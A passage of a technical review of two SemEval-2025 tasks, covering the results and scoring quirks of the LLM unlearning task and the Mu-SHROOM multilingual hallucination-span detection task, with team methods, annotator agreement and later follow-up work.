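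Even when the code works, a system's score depends on the random seed. Bronec and Helcl trained the 7B model five times with their submitted settings, changing only the seed, and the final score averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.074. If other systems vary as much, the gap of 0.017 between ZJUKLAB and YNU could easily be due to chance, but AILS-NTUA's lead of 0.219 probably reflects a real difference.

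### Two swapped rows in the overview paper

The ZJUKLAB and YNU labels appear to be swapped in the overview's table of the twelve separate scores behind each 7B task aggregate. The row labelled ZJUKLAB has a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's official task aggregate, and the row labelled YNU has 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's. The other three rows match their official aggregates. Both teams' papers report the same aggregates as the leaderboard, so the mistake is almost certainly in this table.

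The forget-set scores of 0.980 and above that the table credits to ZJUKLAB probably belong to YNU, as does the accuracy of only 0.527 on questions about the stories that the model should have kept. The organizers praise YNU for nearly perfect results on the invented biographies, but those results are probably ZJUKLAB's.

### How close the winner came

Ramakrishna and colleagues conclude that balancing forgetting against usefulness is still an open problem. The winning model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, losing about a fifth of its margin over random guessing. Teams that preserved more of the model's ability did worse on forgetting or on the MIA score.

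The winning model also produced garbage for some prompts. When Premptis and colleagues asked for the birth date of Antoinette Gold, an invented person in the forget set, the model repeated "25" over and over. On the retain set, it sometimes kept going after giving the right answer, as when it named a band's two founders and then added an album title.

Like the organizers, the team trained the original OLMo model on retain data alone for comparison, using the public part of that data. When prompted for Antoinette Gold's birth date, this model gave a wrong but ordinary date, 1980-05-02. Its MIA score was 0.898 and its task aggregate only 0.844, even though it had memorized the retain set almost perfectly.

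The invented biographies account for most of the shortfall. They are so similar that the model's completions for unseen people scored 0.594 on ROUGE-L. The model also answered 19 per cent of the questions about those people correctly. One question in five asks for an email address, and anyone who has seen the pattern can work out the address from the name.

The AILS-NTUA entry scored 0.827, which is therefore close to what retraining achieves, although one score comes from public data and the other from hidden data. ZJUKLAB and SHA256 had task aggregates of 0.944 and 0.964, higher than retraining would give, because of the flaw in the formula described earlier, not because they unlearned better.

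### Later work

Five of the task's organizers have since proposed a method that makes a model unlearn only some of a document's tokens. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual methods target every token, including pronouns, prepositions and common nouns that carry general knowledge. Unlearning fewer tokens might reduce the kind of damage seen in Task 4, where a model trained to forget a biography could lose the ability to write a normal sentence about anyone.

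*ALTER* also works at the token level and, like the winning system, uses LoRA. It picks out tokens the model is uncertain about, then confines the forgetting to a separate part of the LoRA add-on. Its forget quality is over 95 per cent on three other benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge). These figures are not comparable with the Task 4 leaderboard, which used different data and a different score. Other studies have found that content removed from a model can often be recovered.

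## Mu-SHROOM: marking hallucinations in 14 languages

In Mu-SHROOM, each team received questions with a language model's answers and had to mark the characters that were false. Ten of the 14 languages are European (English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Czech, Swedish and Finnish), and the other four are Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese. One English question asks what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The model's answer misspells her name, changes the gold medal to silver and wrongly places the event at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing.

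### The questions and the annotators

Vázquez and colleagues wrote closed factual questions from Wikipedia pages and collected answers from 38 models with public weights. For each question, they picked one answer by hand that seemed worth annotating. At least three annotators then marked the false parts of that answer. They were told to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to correct it.

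Ten languages each had about 50 validation items, which teams could use for tuning, and about 150 test items. The other four, Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi, each had about 100 test items and no validation items. The organizers also released 3,351 unannotated answers in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Teams that wanted to train a detector therefore had to find or make most of their training data themselves.

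The organizers chose answers that looked interesting, so the test set does not measure how often models hallucinate. To measure that, they took a separate random sample of 100 outputs in each of nine languages.

### Two scores

Teams submitted two things for each answer: the spans they judged false, and a probability for each character. Intersection over union (IoU) scores the spans. If $S$ is the set of characters that the system marked and $A$ is the set that more than half of the annotators marked, then

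$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap A|}{|S \cup A|}$$

Suppose a model answers "The tower opened in 1891." and the year is wrong. Two annotators mark "1891" and one marks "in 1891". The majority span is "1891", which has 4 characters. A system that marks "in 1891" marks 7 characters, 4 of them correctly, so its IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. A system that marks all 25 characters gets 4/25, or 0.16.

The correlation score (ρ) is the rank correlation between the probability a system gives each character and the share of annotators who marked that character. In the example, that share is 1 for the year, 1/3 for "in" and the space after it, and 0 for everything else. A system does well on ρ if its probabilities put the characters in the same order as these shares, even if the values differ.

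| Output for "The tower opened in 1891." | IoU | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Marks "1891", with probability 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Marks "in 1891", with probability 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Marks "1891", with probability 0.9, and gives "in" and the space 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks everything, with probability 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Marking only the year matches the majority exactly but leaves out the view of the annotator who also marked "in". The last system gives every character the same probability, so there is no ranking to compare, and the scoring program counts the comparison as 0 (or as 1 if the annotators' shares are also all equal).

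A trivial baseline that marks nothing helps with interpreting the real scores. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists its results for every language. The baseline gets an IoU of 1 when the majority of annotators also marked nothing, and 0 otherwise. Its average in English was 0.0325, which is 5 answers out of 154. Its highest average was 0.13, in Czech, and it scored 0 in Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi and Italian. Nearly every test answer therefore contained an error, so a system could safely assume that there was something to find, which a tool that checks answers in everyday use can't do.

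The other baseline marks every character, so its IoU is the average share of the text that the majority of annotators marked. The baseline scored 0.19 in Spanish, 0.35 in English and 0.54 in Swedish, so a system with an IoU of 0.5 would be well above it in Spanish but slightly below it in Swedish.

### How far the annotators agreed

Agreement between annotators on the test sets ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. The number of annotators explains some of this gap. English answers had up to 12 annotators (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025, *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*), and each extra person may disagree about where an error begins and ends. If a fourth annotator marked "opened in 1891" in the example above, the number of characters marked by at least one annotator would rise from 7 to 14, while the number marked by all of them would stay at 4.

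But I doubt that pool size is the whole explanation.

 

Members of the UCSC team annotated the English validation set themselves. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, report that the members' marks had an average IoU of only 0.43 with the official majority spans, and the best member reached 0.48. Each score compares one person with a fixed set of spans, so it does not automatically fall as the number of annotators grows. The members lacked the Wikipedia pages behind the questions and may have followed different guidelines. Still, Huang and colleagues found that people marked different spans even when they agreed on the facts.

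Agreement in English can be much higher. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports an average pairwise IoU of 0.77 among three people who marked 100 English answers for PsiloQA, a later dataset. The errors in that dataset are mostly a single span of a few words, which probably makes them easier to mark consistently. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Advacheck at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, also noticed inconsistencies in Mu-SHROOM's official spans and suspect that these affected every team's score.

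### Four approaches to finding the errors

UCSC's system works in three steps: it retrieves evidence, detects the false content and maps that content back to characters in the answer. For the first step, the team sent each question to Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a search service built on a language model. It also tried searching for the individual claims in the answer. For the other two steps it compared three methods:

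- A language model copies out the parts of the answer that the evidence does not support, and the program looks for those exact strings in the answer.
- The program turns the evidence into a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them), checks each fact in the answer against it, and asks a language model which words expressed the false facts.
- A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and every word that it deleted or replaced counts as false.

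With evidence from the question search, the simplest method, copying out unsupported text, did best on the English test set, with an IoU of 0.56. Minimal correction reached 0.53 and the knowledge graph 0.22. The graph was reasonably good at identifying false facts, but the language model was very unreliable at tracing them back to the right words.

The team then used a program called MIPROv2 to search for better prompts, trying out instructions and examples on the validation set. Averaged over the 14 languages, this raised GPT-4o's IoU from 0.58 to 0.61. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also reached 0.61 without MIPROv2.

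To improve ρ, the team imitated a group of annotators. It ran five different systems and used the share that marked each character as the probability that the character was hallucinated. Matching the annotators' partial disagreement raises ρ, and a single system that outputs only "false" or "not false" can't do that. In English, the best of the five systems had a ρ of 0.55, and the combination had 0.65.

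MSA, a team from MSA University in Egypt, used a similar idea without retrieval. One language model proposes spans that may be false, and three others each estimate the probability that a span is false. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took turns as the proposer. The system keeps a span if the average probability is at least 0.7. On the validation data, a threshold of 0.5 let through too many false alarms, and 0.8 missed subtle errors.

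MSA's prompt defines a hallucination as anything that the question does not support. Taken literally, this would include most correct answers, since a factual question rarely contains its own answer. The broad definition may not have hurt the team's results much, because nearly every answer in the test set contained an error.

Scores depended a good deal on the proposer. In Italian, the IoU was 0.736 with GPT-4o and 0.484 with Qwen2.5-Max, but in Hindi Qwen2.5-Max was the best of the four proposers. Hikal and colleagues report their ranks for the best proposer in each language, which slightly overstates the method's performance, because someone using it on new text would have to choose a proposer in advance.

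In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025) made their own training data by having GPT-4o write questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages. Various models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked whatever contradicted the correct answer. This produced 52,271 examples without human annotation. The SmurfCat team later published PsiloQA, a larger dataset made in the same way.

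The team fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-7B model on these examples and two existing datasets. For each test question, the system searched the web, kept the relevant Wikipedia summaries and gave them to the model, which put tags around the false spans. The team sampled five versions of the tagged answer and used the frequency of each span as its probability.

SmurfCat combined this with a second detector based on uncertainty. If a model gave a token a low probability when writing it, the token may be a guess. The detector takes three measures of uncertainty for a token and its neighbours, and a small trained model converts them into the probability that the token is false. The detector needs no outside evidence, but it needs access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

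The keepitsimple team, Vemula and Krishnamurthy, relied on uncertainty alone and did no training. Their system generated 20 new answers to each question and compared short stretches of the original answer with them. Repeated answers should agree on facts the model has learned and vary where it hallucinates. However, the team sampled from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, instead of the models that had written the original answers, so the system measured Llama's uncertainty. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, whether or not the answer is right.

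These are the average IoU scores over all 14 languages, calculated for UCSC, keepitsimple and the baseline from their results in each language:

| System | What it relies on | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Marks every character | 0.345 |
| keepitsimple | Variation among a stand-in model's answers | 0.371 |
| SmurfCat, uncertainty only | Token probabilities of the original model | 0.457 |
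| SmurfCat, retrieval only | Wikipedia summaries and synthetic training data | 0.566 |
| SmurfCat, merged | Both | 0.581 |
| UCSC, GPT-4o with optimized prompt | Web search | 0.608 |

Uncertainty added little once a system had evidence. Merging raised SmurfCat's IoU by only 0.015 and lowered its ρ from 0.575 to 0.529, although other merging weights gave a ρ of 0.583 at almost the same IoU. The keepitsimple system was barely better than marking all text as hallucinated, and it was worse in Finnish, Swedish and Chinese.

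### The results

The 43 teams averaged about 61 submissions each. UCSC won five languages (Catalan, Finnish, German, Italian and Swedish) and had the best average rank, 2.6. MSA won Arabic and Basque, and iai_MSU won English. *iai_MSU at SemEval-2025 Task-3* (Pukemo, Levykin and colleagues, 2025) describes the English winner's system, which first checks claims against retrieved sources and then has the model refine its own output.

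The highest IoU in each language ranged from 0.53 in Spanish to about 0.79 in Italian. Even in Italian, about a fifth of the characters marked by either the best system or the majority of annotators were, on average, marked by only one of them. UCSC was weakest in Chinese, where it came ninth. Its best configuration there had an IoU of 0.47, about the same as marking every character.

The best system from Huang and colleagues reached an IoU of 0.57 on the English validation set, against 0.48 for their best human annotator. They write that simple prompting with good context detects hallucinations with better-than-human accuracy. But the team had tuned its prompts on the official annotations, while its annotators worked without the reference pages. The comparison shows that the system predicts the official spans better than those annotators did, but not that it is better at spotting falsehoods.

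ATLANTIS won Spanish on IoU with a ρ of only 0.0132, the same as the trivial baselines got by giving every character the same probability. The team's spans were good, but its probabilities evidently carried no information. HausaNLP had the reverse problem in English, with a respectable ρ of 0.42 but an IoU of 0.0325, which is exactly the score for marking nothing. The submission probably contained almost no marked spans, and a lower probability threshold might have fixed much of this. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) instead call the low overlap unsurprising given how intricate the problem is.

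Small choices about span boundaries also affected the rankings. When SmurfCat stripped punctuation and spaces from the ends of its spans, its English IoU rose by 2.2 per cent, enough to move it from ninth to sixth. Vázquez and colleagues did not generally find statistically significant differences between neighbouring ranks.

### Did retrieval make the difference?

Teams reported using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model documents found by search before it answers or judges, in 52.6 per cent of submissions. A randomly chosen submission with RAG had a 69.8 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

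This figure alone can't show that retrieval caused the improvement. Teams that built a retrieval step may also have used stronger models or spent more time on the task. The descriptions were also self-reported. Submissions from one team are not independent, so a team that submitted many runs of a good system counts many times.

UCSC's experiments are better evidence because they changed only the context, not the model or method. Retrieved context raised the IoU on the English test set from 0.44 to 0.56. On the validation data, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.44 to 0.57 in German but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.63 in Hindi. Translating questions into English before searching made the results slightly worse on average.

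MSA is the main counterexample. Its system had several strong models check each other, and with Gemini as the proposer throughout, it averaged 0.622 over the 11 languages MSA reported. That is almost as good as UCSC's optimized system, which used GPT-4o with a search engine and averaged 0.630 over the same languages. Outside evidence probably matters more for a weaker model, which knows fewer facts.

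### A later result with a much smaller model

The competition's leading systems used models from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Later work on the dataset has also produced smaller, cheaper detectors. In the PsiloQA paper, Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT, a multilingual model with 307 million weights, less than a twentieth of the size of SmurfCat's Qwen model. The fine-tuned model takes a context passage, the question and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or not. The training set had 63,792 examples, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535.

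On the Mu-SHROOM test set, mmBERT's average IoU over the 14 languages was 0.572, close to that of SmurfCat's merged system. In German it scored 0.641, slightly above the 0.63 of UCSC, which won in that language. But it scored only 0.482 in Basque, where MSA had won with 0.612, and in Swedish and Chinese it scored lower than marking every character would have.

Training on all the languages together usually helped. The IoU in Arabic rose from 0.472 with only Arabic training data to 0.659 with the full set, though in Finnish it fell from 0.617 to 0.517. The synthetic data also worked better than the human annotations in RAGTruth, an English dataset. mmBERT scored 0.585 on Mu-SHROOM's English test set after training on the English part of PsiloQA, and 0.403 after training on RAGTruth's questions and answers. PsiloQA is larger, and it resembles the test more closely because its questions also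 come from Wikipedia and its wrong answers come from the same models that the Mu-SHROOM organizers used.
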